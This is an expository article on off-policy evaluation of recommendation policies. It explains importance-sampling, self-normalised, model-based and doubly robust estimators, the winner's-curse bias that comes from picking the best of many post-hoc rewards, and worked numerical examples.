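# Off-policy evaluation under many reward functions written after the data were logged, and the selection bias that follows

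## Background: scoring old decisions under new rewards, and why the best score misleads

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would have done, using only records of a different rule's decisions. Web companies use it to judge new ways of ranking articles or advertisements before any reader sees them, and medical researchers use it to judge treatment rules that would be unsafe to try on patients. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn a reward, where a decision rule is called a "policy".

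The records usually outlast their original purpose, so an analyst can return to them years later and score them by many standards that nobody had in mind when the data were collected. Each score is an estimate with some error. If the analyst reports whichever policy or standard came out best, the reported figure will be too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be one who overestimated the prize's value.

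### One log, many policies

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the software that picked the top stories on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news site. Each time a reader opened the page, the software received a context: the reader's location and, for logged-in readers, details such as age and the topics of earlier clicks. Its action was to put one of a few dozen articles chosen by editors in the most prominent slot. It then waited ten minutes for a click, and stored the context, the article, any click, and the probability with which it had chosen that article. The software randomised its choices deliberately. In 33% of cases it drew an article uniformly at random, and otherwise it followed a default rule. With thirty articles on offer, every article had at least a 1.1% chance of being chosen.

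A fixed record of this kind is a log, and the rule that chose the actions in it is the logging policy. A candidate policy is any rule whose performance someone wants to know without deploying it, say "sports first for readers under thirty". Its value is the average reward it would earn in deployment, under one stated reward. With context $x$, action $a$ and recorded outcome $y$,

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(x)}\big[\,r(x,a,y)\,\big].$$

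The subscript matters, because the same policy has a different value under each reward $r$.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertisement placement, examines the counterfactual question of how the system would have performed if another model had been in place while the data were collected. The simplest estimator keeps the rows in which the logged action matches what the candidate policy would have done, and gives more weight to actions the logging policy was less likely to take. If the logging policy had a 1.1% chance of choosing an article, a matching row with that article counts about 91 times. This multiplier, called the importance weight, is the candidate policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's.

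Each logged decision can be used to score every candidate policy that would have made the same decision. An A/B test sends a share of live traffic to each policy, so the traffic it needs grows in proportion to the number of policies. With a randomised log, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. Because extra candidates need so little extra data, evaluators normally compare many of them.

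The estimates rest on assumptions about the world. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which values many candidate rankings from one production log of an advertising system, assumes that each candidate can run again on the logged contexts, and that a given advertisement in a given context has the same reward distribution whichever policy placed it. Breaking news violates the second assumption, and MSN's readers did change their interests in large numbers when it came. Slow reactions are harder to spot. A policy can raise revenue today by annoying people who will leave in a month, and a log of single page views does not link the revenue to the departures. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* therefore recommends measuring proxies for satisfaction alongside revenue, such as human judges' ratings of how relevant the advertisements were.

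### When a later reward can be scored

Suppose the site's editors decide to reward satisfaction instead of clicks, because a misleading headline gets as many clicks as a good article. The log doesn't record satisfaction, but it may record reading time, which they can use to define a post-hoc reward, a scoring rule for outcomes written after the log is complete. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) describes a dataset of 751 million instances from articles on the Chinese app WeChat, with 104 million clicks but 89.6 million "valid reads". Roughly one click in seven earns something under a reward for clicks and nothing under a reward for valid reads.

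The new reward has to be computable from what the site recorded. *Time Matters* (2024) examined MSN News clicks from one day, 18 July 2023, and found that 89% led to more than five seconds of reading. A reward for reads over five seconds would nearly reproduce the click count, so a reward that separates readers more sharply needs a higher threshold. The reading time arrived late for about 5% of clicks, and the log held a placeholder of −1 for them. An analyst can drop those rows, fill them in or count them as zero, and each option makes a slightly different reward. An analyst also can't tell from a row that closes after ten minutes whether the reader came back the next day, unless an identifier links the row to later visits.

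The log also needs overlap, meaning that the logging policy must sometimes have taken every action that the candidate would take. Where the editors' ordering ran without any randomisation, MSN could not evaluate the articles that ordering left out, under any reward. A fitted model will still produce a figure for such articles, but only by extrapolating from others. Overlap depends on the two policies and not on the reward, but a new reward tends to lead to new candidates. A policy built to maximise reading time will favour long features, which a click-driven logging policy may hardly ever have shown.

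Engineers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error. This motivated Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, to study how much data a learner must collect to find near-optimal policies for any reward named later. In problems where actions lead from one state to another, the learner needs more data than it would for a single reward known beforehand, by a factor of about the number of states. Few logs come from exploration designed for this purpose.

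Logging errors corrupt the estimates for every reward function. At MSN, for example, editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the software. When this happens, a typical system logs the article the editors chose with the probability of the one the software chose, so every importance weight computed from that row is wrong.

### Picking a policy, a reward or an estimator

An analyst who scores ten candidate policies under five definitions of satisfaction, using four estimators, gets 200 numbers from one log. Reporting the best of them can involve choosing a policy, a reward and an estimator, and these choices raise different problems.

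Policies differ in their true values, so a search among them can find a better one. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example using hourly records of blood glucose and insulin doses from six people with type 1 diabetes. The reward is zero when glucose is in the normal range and negative otherwise, a rule that could be written long after the readings were taken. Shi estimated the return of policies from ten versions of a model, which differed in how many past hours they took into account. The four-hour version scored highest, at −52.57, compared with −54.85 for the eight-hour version. Separate hypothesis tests had also pointed to four hours, so the choice has support beyond its score. Shi fitted each policy on three patients and scored it on the other three, which avoids scoring a policy on the data that produced it. But −52.57 is still the highest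 of ten noisy estimates, so it probably overstates the policy's true return.

A policy has one true value under a given reward, so any disagreement among estimators of that value is error. Someone who tries four estimators and reports the highest estimate gets a larger number without having found a better policy.

Choosing a different reward changes what the evaluation measures. The WeChat study trained four models for different objectives. The model trained on clicks alone was the best at predicting clicks but the worst at predicting valid reads, scoring 0.781 against 0.797 for the best model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These are prediction scores, not policy values, but the ranking of policy values can reverse in the same way, and the logged data can't be used to determine which ranking should count.

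The analyst also can't choose a reward by taking the one with the highest value, because the values are in different units. Suppose a candidate policy earns 0.042 clicks per visit, 41 seconds of reading and 3.9 points on a five-point survey. Measuring reading time in minutes would turn 41 into 0.68. Calling one reward "best" requires a standard from outside the list. MSN's team had such a standard. After optimising clicks, they checked sessions per user and average session length and found that both had held steady or improved, which is decent evidence that clicks were a serviceable reward on that page at that time.

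Without an outside standard, an analyst can at least put the rewards on a common scale by taking the gain over the logging policy $\pi_0$ in standard errors:

$$z_r = \frac{\hat V_r(\pi) - \hat V_r(\pi_0)}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a policy to optimize both the expected objective and a score of this type. If clicks rise from 0.040 to 0.042 with a standard error of 0.001, then $z$ is 2. If reading time rises from 38 to 41 seconds with a standard error of 2, $z$ is 1.5. The gain in clicks is better established, but whether it matters more than three extra seconds of reading depends on what the site is for. The score also favours rewards that vary little from visit to visit, and it grows with the size of the log, so a trivial gain can have a large $z$.

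### Why the highest estimate is too high

Let $V_1,\dots,V_K$ be true values in the same units, and let $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_K$ be unbiased estimates of them, each correct on average over repeated logs. The highest estimate is at least as large as any particular one, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat V_j\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_k\big] = V_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

$$\text{and therefore}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat V_j\big] \;\ge\; \max_k V_k .$$

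If the policy with the highest score is not truly the best one, its true value is lower than the best policy's, and the overstatement is larger still. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis. The winning score is biased even when every policy's estimate is unbiased, because which policy wins depends on the randomness in the log. Each estimate is right on average over all possible logs, but it is reported only for the logs where it beat the others, and overestimates are more common in those logs.

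The proof requires unbiased estimates, but not normal errors, independence or equal noise. Estimates from a fitted outcome model are often biased even before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that they can stay biased even when separate data are used for choosing and for evaluating.

The size of the excess depends on $K$. It is easiest to calculate when all the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal with the same standard error. The expected maximum, in standard errors, is then

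$$m_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for up to ten options. For 100, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average distance of 5.015 from lowest to highest, and by symmetry the maximum is half of that. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, supplies the figure for 1,000. The last column below applies these multipliers to an invented site where every policy has a true click rate of 4.0% and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

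| Estimates compared | Expected maximum error, in standard errors | Average click rate of the "best" policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.06% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.15% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.25% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.32% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of comparisons, $K$; *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that it is at most $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard errors. The first ten comparisons add 1.54 standard errors, almost as much as the 1.70 added by the next 990, so an analyst who tried only a few variants has already taken on much of the bias.

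When estimates are independent and equally noisy, the highest score overstates its policy's true value most if all the policies are equally good. If one policy is clearly better, it scores highest in most logs, and its lead depends less on luck. With three policies whose true values lie one standard error apart, the expected overstatement is 0.54 standard errors, down from 0.85 when they are equal, and the best policy scores highest 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Because of a simulation error, the original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which understates the bias by more than half.

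Correlated errors also shrink the excess, and they are usual when policies are scored on the same log. Two policies that would show the same article to most readers are scored on mostly the same rows, so a lucky batch of clicks raises both scores. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, where the analyst is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high in 75% of cases, and the higher rating overstates by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, both ratings are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero.

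For normal errors with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, one can split each error into a shared part and an independent part. The shared part moves every estimate equally and averages to zero, which leaves an expected excess of $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K$ standard errors. A hundred policies with errors correlated at 0.9 thus produce an excess of 0.79 standard errors, slightly less than three policies with independent errors would. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, states the general inequality that if the mean-square difference between every pair of centred normal variables in one set is no larger than that between the matching pair in another, the first set's expected maximum is no larger than the second's. Negative correlation increases the excess, and can arise between rewards that trade off against each other, such as revenue per page and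 reader satisfaction.

In practice, the bias is worse than the table suggests for two reasons. First, candidates that differ greatly from the logging policy rely on a few heavily weighted rows, so their estimates are noisier and more likely to rank first by luck. Second, a learning algorithm often chooses among far more candidates than anyone has counted. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines policies that pick a fixed number of units to treat. An algorithm that learns such a policy from a log favours units whose scores are inflated by noise, so scoring the policy on the same log overstates how well it would perform.

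### Twenty rewards and one mediocre policy

The same arithmetic applies to significance tests, and there the rewards can keep their own units. Take a candidate policy that is exactly as good as the existing one under each of 20 rewards. Test it under each reward at the 5% level, so that each test has a 5% chance of declaring an improvement by mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

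$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

The best of 20 independent $z$-scores averages 1.87, which exceeds the 1.64 required by a one-sided 5% test. An analyst who reports only the reward that passed the test therefore has an apparently significant result for a policy that improves nothing.

Rewards from one log are correlated, since clicks, valid reads and reading time all describe the same visits. The chance of at least one false success among twenty such rewards will usually be below the 64% for independent rewards, and for twenty copies of a single reward it is 5%. The expected number of false successes is one whether or not the rewards are correlated. Correlation only changes how they are distributed, so that most logs yield none and a few yield several.

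### A bad choice and an inflated number

Overstating the winner's value is a different fault from picking the wrong winner. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two for randomised experiments, and their definitions carry over to logs. Say policy A has a true click rate of 4.1% and policy B one of 4.0%, and the log happens to give estimates of 4.05% and 4.20%. The analyst picks B. The report overstates B by 0.20 points. The site also loses 0.10 points by not running A, which is the regret. Measured against the best available policy, the reported number is 0.10 points too high, and the three quantities always fit together:

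$$\underbrace{\hat V_{B} - V_{B}}_{0.20} \;-\; \underbrace{(\hat V_{B} - V_{A})}_{0.10} \;=\; \underbrace{V_{A} - V_{B}}_{0.10}.$$

When all the candidates are equally good, no choice is a mistake, yet the overstatement is at its largest. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a statistician who had published on the same effect independently of Smith and Winkler, stresses that the optimizer's decision may be sound even though the forecast is too optimistic. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would improve the forecast without changing the decision.

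The winner's inflated score does harm when someone compares it with anything other than the competing policies' scores. A site that must pay to replace its current policy needs to know whether the winner's gain covers the cost, and an overestimate can lead to a switch that loses money. The remedy therefore depends on whether the aim is to choose a policy or to estimate the winner's value. In simulated two-arm experiments with 20 to 100 participants, Berman and colleagues found that the best way to choose was to take the treatment with the higher average on all the data. Unless the treatments differ widely, they recommend estimating the winner's value by choosing on one half of the data, estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

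A lower confidence bound is a number computed from data so that it falls below the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. That probability applies to a policy and reward fixed beforehand. It doesn't apply to the highest of many bounds, just as the highest of many unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. A held-out log is data that the analyst reserves for one final estimate and doesn't use to choose the policy, reward or estimator. Holding out half the rows makes the standard error of that estimate about 1.4 times as large as the full log would give, and leaves only the other half for making the choice.

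## An eight-row log scored under several rewards

Suppose a site tosses a fair coin to decide whether each visitor sees article A or article B. After eight visits, the log contains five A rows, three with a click, and three B rows, two with a click. The candidate policies are "always A" and "always B". The first reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The log contains no information about the visitors, so the arithmetic is easy to do by hand.

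### Four estimates of the same value

Importance sampling multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and averages over all $n$ rows:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The coin flip gave A half the time, and "always A" chooses it every time, so A rows have weight 2 and B rows have weight 0. The A rows contain three clicks, so the estimate for "always A" is 3 × 2 / 8 = 0.75. For "always B" the weights are swapped, and the two clicks in the B rows give 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.50.

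The estimator is unbiased if the logged probabilities are correct and the log has overlap with the candidate. The coin shows A on half of all visits on average, and doubling the A rows makes up for the missing half only on average. In this log A came up five times instead of four, so the doubled rows stand for ten visits instead of eight. This is the only reason the estimate of 0.75 exceeds the 0.60 click rate of the A rows. If six of the eight rows had been clicks on A, the estimate would have been 1.5 clicks per visit, which is impossible. The errors grow as the logged probabilities shrink. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces the variance but adds bias. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024) point out in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* that the cap is another setting to tune.

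The self-normalised estimator divides by the average weight $\bar w$ instead of relying on it to be 1:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\hat V_{\text{IS}}(\pi)}{\bar w}.$$

The average weight $\bar w$ is 10/8 = 1.25 for "always A" and 6/8 = 0.75 for "always B". Dividing each policy's estimate by its average weight gives 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B, so B is now ahead. This estimator is biased, because a ratio of two averages can be wrong on average even when both averages are right on average. It is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the log grows, because $\bar w$ converges to 1. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so in a large log it matters much less than the random error.

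Self-normalisation adds some bias but reduces variance, a trade that is most attractive when the weights vary a lot. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) compares an importance-sampling estimator for ranked lists before and after self-normalisation. With lists of fourteen items, the squared bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0 while the variance fell from 314 to 6.5.

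Self-normalisation can also hide a failure of overlap. Suppose the site adds an article C that the coin never selects, and a candidate policy shows C on 90% of visits and A on the rest. The A rows then have weight 0.2. Importance sampling gives 0.075, as if C never earned a click. Self-normalisation scales the small weights back up and returns 0.60, the click rate of A, even though the policy shows A on only 10% of visits. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how, under such conditions, an algorithm searching for the policy with the highest self-normalised score can raise that score by moving probability away from the logged data.

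A model-based estimator, also called the direct method, fits a function $\hat f(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of each action, then averages its predictions over the actions the candidate would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{MB}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a).$$

The simplest model predicts each article's average reward in the log, so the estimates are again 0.60 and 0.67. They match the self-normalised estimates because both methods reduce to the same two click rates here, so their agreement is no extra evidence. The estimates would differ if the model used visitor details or used one article's data to predict another's clicks.

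The model-based estimate is unbiased if the model's predictions are right on average for the actions the candidate would take. It needs no logged probabilities and usually varies less than a weighted estimate. But *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) notes that the analyst normally fits the model before knowing the candidate. The model may therefore be accurate for actions the candidate rarely takes and poor for the ones it takes often. More data doesn't correct a model of the wrong form, and the model's systematic errors can look like gains, as they do in refugee placement.

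The doubly robust estimator starts from the model and adds a weighted correction for its errors on the logged rows:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{MB}}(\pi) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(r_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

The reward model can be crude. *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues) mentions predicting 0.5 everywhere when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For "always A", three clicks each exceed that prediction by 0.5 and two non-clicks each fall short by 0.5, a net surplus of 0.5. Doubling the surplus and dividing by eight gives a correction of 0.125, which is added to 0.5 for an estimate of 0.625. "Always B" has two clicks and one non-click, so its surplus and estimate are the same.

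The estimator is unbiased if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are correct, provided the analyst fitted the model on separate data. Dudík, Langford and Li show that its bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the probabilities. The same product explains the gap between 0.625 and 0.60 in this log. A came up 25% more often than its share, and the model's prediction of 0.5 is 0.10 below A's click rate, so the product is 0.025.

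A reasonable model also reduces the variance. If A's true click rate is 0.60, the standard error for "always A" is 0.32 with importance sampling and 0.25 with the doubly robust estimator. In importance sampling, one term of the variance is the squared expected reward times $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the logged action's probability. The doubly robust estimator replaces the squared expected reward with the squared model error, which lowers the standard error. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 1 for a fair coin, but about 90 at MSN's minimum probability of 1.1%. When both the model and the probabilities are badly wrong, the doubly robust correction can make the estimate worse.

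The estimated advantage of A over B is therefore +0.25, −0.07, −0.07 or 0, depending on the estimator. An analyst who chooses the estimator after seeing these results can report a win for either article or a tie. With far more than eight rows, the analyst could use a method from Cief and colleagues that chooses an estimator without considering which policy wins. It computes each estimator on one part of the log, compares it with an unbiased estimate from the rest, repeats this over many random splits, and keeps the estimator with the smallest average squared difference.

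### Moving the zero point

Scoring a click as 0 and no click as −1 lowers every reward by 1. Each policy's true value also falls by 1, so the true ranking stays the same, but the importance sampling ranking changes. "Always A" has two non-clicks at weight 2, which gives −0.50, and "always B" has one, which gives −0.25, so A goes from 0.25 ahead to 0.25 behind.

The average weight explains the reversal. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the estimate by

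$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}(\pi; r+c) = \hat V_{\text{IS}}(\pi; r) + c\,\bar w.$$

Subtracting 1 from the rewards therefore lowered the estimate for "always A" by 1.25 but the estimate for "always B" by only 0.75. The two policies tie when $c=-0.5$. The constant has the right effect on average over many logs, because the expected value of $\bar w$ is 1, but an analyst has only one log. Two teams that want the same thing could pick different articles if one writes it as a bonus for clicks and the other as a penalty for no click.

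*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) proves the corresponding result for estimates of a treatment's effect and recommends dividing by the average weights. In the eight-row log, this gives −0.40 for A and −0.33 for B. Both estimates have fallen by exactly 1, and B still leads by 0.07.

The doubly robust estimate also falls by exactly 1 if the analyst refits the model. The constant prediction becomes −0.5, and both policies get −0.375. If the analyst leaves the prediction at 0.5 by mistake, A gets −0.625 and B gets −0.125. The software would not flag the mistake, because the estimator is still unbiased with a fixed constant and correct probabilities. But the model's error for A is now 0.90 instead of 0.10, and the estimator multiplies that error by the chance surplus of A rows.

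A doubly robust estimate with a constant model $\beta$ amounts to subtracting $\beta$ from every reward, applying importance sampling, and adding $\beta$ back. Choosing the zero point of a reward is thus the same as choosing a baseline. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, puts importance sampling, self-normalisation and the doubly robust estimator into one family of baseline corrections, and derives the constant that minimises the variance:

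$$\beta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,\,wr)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that, in a large log, self-normalisation behaves like a baseline equal to the candidate's true value. For "always A" with a fair coin, that value is the best constant to use as a baseline. For a policy that shows A on three visits out of four, the best constant is 0.57 but the policy's value is 0.62, if the true click rates match those in the log. The difference in variance is tiny here, but it can be large when the candidate and the logging policy differ a lot. However, the best constant must be estimated from data, and estimating it on the same log as the value brings back a bias of order $1/n$. Using separate parts of the log for the two estimates avoids this bias.

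*Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) finds that variance in randomised experiments also depends on where zero is set on the outcome scale. When the two treatment groups are the same size, variance is lowest if a shift leaves the outcomes roughly balanced around zero. With click rates near 60%, this would take a shift of about −0.6, which neither click reward applies.

### Policies that exploit the weights

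The two candidates so far were both written without looking at the log. A learning algorithm searches through many more and can exploit the average weight. Suppose the eight rows come from eight recognisable visitors, and the algorithm may assign either article to each.

| Policy | Average weight | Importance sampling, click = 1 | Importance sampling, no click = −1 | Self-normalised, click = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
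| Repeat every logged choice | 2.00 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.625 |
| Reverse every logged choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Repeat choices that got a click, reverse the others | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

Repeating every logged choice appears to earn 1.25 clicks per visit, although no visit can earn more than one. With the penalty version of the reward, reversing every logged choice gets a perfect score of zero, because no row in the log matches the reversed choices. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this problem propensity overfitting, in which the algorithm improves its score by inflating or shrinking the weights instead of finding better actions.

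The inflation has no fixed upper limit. One version of their example has 100 contexts and 100 actions. The right action earns 2, any other action earns 1, and the logging policy chooses uniformly at random. If every row has a different context, a policy that repeats the logged actions has weight 100 on each row, so its estimated value is at least 100, even though no policy's true value can exceed 2.

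To test this in practice, Swaminathan and Joachims turned labelled datasets into logs. A weak classifier chose labels, and the learning algorithm received only the number that were wrong. On the TMC dataset, which has 22 possible labels, they shifted the losses to be all positive or all negative. With positive losses, the policy learned by importance sampling had an average weight of 0.000 and got 17.3 labels wrong per test item, worse than random guessing. With negative losses, the average weight was 2.80 and the policy got 2.15 labels wrong. The self-normalised version had an average weight of 0.94 and got about 2.07 wrong under either shift.

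*Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) assigns a loss of 1 to a bad outcome for a hospital patient and 0 to a good one. An algorithm can reduce the importance-sampling estimate of this loss to zero by recommending that every patient receive a different treatment from the one the physicians gave.

Comparing the average weight with 1 is quick, and an analyst needs to do it only once per policy because it does not involve the reward. But it does not catch the last policy in the table. That policy keeps the lucky rows and discards the unlucky ones, yet its average weight is 1.25, the same as for the harmless "always A". Its self-normalised score of 1.00 is ordinary overfitting to noise in the rewards. Swaminathan and Joachims's learning method also penalises variance for this reason. Without the penalty, the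 policy learned with the self-normalised estimator got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the 3.44 of the classifier that produced the log.

### Adding complaints

Suppose the site later discovers that one of the three visitors who clicked on A also filed a complaint. The editors write a third reward, one point for a click minus two for each complaint, so that visitor's row scores −1 instead of 1. The weights don't change. For the doubly robust estimate, suppose the model gives every visit a 0.5 probability of a click and zero probability of a complaint. Its prediction is then −0.5 under the second reward and 0.5 under the other two.

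| Estimator | Click = 1 (A, B) | No click = −1 (A, B) | Click minus 2 per complaint (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.75, 0.50 | −0.50, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.50 |
| Self-normalised | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.40, −0.33 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Model-based, article averages | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.40, −0.33 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Doubly robust, constant model | 0.625, 0.625 | −0.375, −0.375 | 0.125, 0.625 |

This time B scores higher than A under all four estimators. Unlike the change of zero point, the change from the first reward alters the objective, but its effect depends entirely on one row. The complaint in that row lowered the importance-sampling estimate for "always A" by half a click.

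Importance weights depend only on the policies and the logged actions, so an analyst can compute them once and apply them to every later reward. A regression that predicts the reward has to be refitted for each new one. An analyst can avoid some of this refitting by predicting the recorded outcomes instead. Separate predictions for clicks and complaints can be combined to predict any reward that is a weighted sum of the two. This doesn't work for every reward. For example, an analyst can't use a model of average reading time to work out how often visitors read for more than a minute.

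Using the same weights for several rewards also gives their estimates shared errors. Suppose clicking and signing up for a newsletter each happen on 60% of visits to A, independently of each other. The importance-sampling estimates of their rates under "always A" still have a correlation of 0.43, because a log with too many A rows inflates both. This correlation is separate from any relation between the outcomes themselves, and with self-normalisation it disappears in large logs.

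Different estimators of one value are correlated for the same reason. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) gives formulas for these covariances, including those of the self-normalised estimator, and uses them to merge several estimates into one. On a public log from a fashion retailer, the merged confidence interval was 47% as wide as the narrowest interval from a single estimator. Merging uses every estimate regardless of its size, so it avoids the bias of reporting only the highest, as long as the analyst chooses the estimators beforehand.

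### Effective sample size

"Always A" gives weight to only five of the eight rows. The usual summary of how much information a weighted log contains is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $10^2/20 = 5$ for "always A" and $6^2/12 = 3$ for "always B". Each equals the number of matching rows because the policy's non-zero weights are all equal. A policy that shows A on three visits out of four has weights of 1.5 on A rows and 0.5 on B rows, which gives $9^2/12 = 6.75$. The coin toss itself has weight 1 on every row, so its effective sample size is 8.

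Effective sample size was originally defined as the number of observations, collected under the candidate policy itself, that would estimate the value with the same variance. That number depends on the reward, as Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) emphasise in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, but the formula is an approximation that omits the reward. The same weights can therefore give a precise estimate under one reward and a very imprecise one under another. "Always A" has an effective sample size of 5 whether the reward counts clicks or complaints, but we can learn much less from five rows about rare complaints than about common clicks.

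The formula also never gives a value below 1, so you can't use it to detect an estimator with infinite variance. It depends only on how evenly the weights are spread. The policy that repeats every logged choice has equal weights of 2 and the maximum effective sample size of 8, but its importance-sampling estimate is an impossible 1.25 clicks per visit.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) still describes the formula as a useful general measure when there are many functions to estimate, but warns that leaving out the function may introduce a substantial error. For a log with many post-hoc rewards, it makes sense to use the formula as a screen. A very low value is a reason to distrust a policy's estimates under every reward, but a high value doesn't replace a standard error for a particular reward.

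### Sequences of decisions

Weights become much harder to manage when each visit involves several decisions. Suppose every visitor sees ten pages and the site tosses its coin on each one. Importance sampling values "always A" over the whole visit by multiplying the ten ratios. On average, only one visit in 1,024 matches on all ten pages, and that visit has a weight of 1,024. A log of 1,000 visits has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no match.

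Per-decision weighting improves on this by using the fact that later choices can't affect earlier rewards. It multiplies the reward at step $t$ by the ratios up to that step only:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi(a_{ik}\mid s_{ik})}{\pi_0(a_{ik}\mid s_{ik})}\right) r_{it}.$$

Here $s$ is the state, meaning the information available when the policy chooses an action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. A click on the first page now has a weight of 2, but one on the tenth page still has a weight of 1,024. The method helps little with a reward that arrives at the end of the visit, such as whether the visitor comes back next week. The products can be reused for any reward, like the weights in the eight-row log.

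A different approach ignores how the visitor reached a page and asks how often each policy leads visitors there. The visitation ratio $\omega(s,a)$ is the candidate's discounted share of visits to a state and action, divided by that pair's share of the log. Multiplying rewards by it gives the value on a per-step scale:

$$V_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\omega(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big].$$

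*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) explains that the same occupancy ratio can be used for every reward that depends on the state and action and has a finite average. The log must cover every state and action the candidate policy would reach.

Their method estimates the ratio without using any reward. It uses the fact that the candidate's share of visits to a pair consists of visits that start there and visits that arrive from elsewhere. It starts with a guess, moves it forward one step using logged transitions, fits a new ratio to the result, and repeats. If the chosen function class contains the true ratio and data are unlimited, each round multiplies the error, measured as relative entropy, by at most $\gamma$.

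The successor representation offers another route to the same ratio. For each starting state, it records the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state:

$$\Psi^\pi(s'\mid s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s')\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Suppose a site has a home page and an article page, and a policy sends visitors back and forth between them, starting from the home page. With $\gamma=0.5$, the expected discounted visits are $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac43$ for the home page and $\tfrac23$ for the article page. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives shares of $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. If a third of the logged rows are home pages and two-thirds are article pages, then for rewards that depend only on the page, the visitation ratios are 2 for the home page and ½ for the article page.

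Those two numbers are enough to compute the value under any such reward. If the reward is 1 on the article page and 0 on the home page, the value is $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac13$. If the reward is reading time, with 10 seconds on the home page and 40 on the article page, we can compute the value without any new learning, and it is $\tfrac13\times2\times10+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12\times40=20$ seconds per step.

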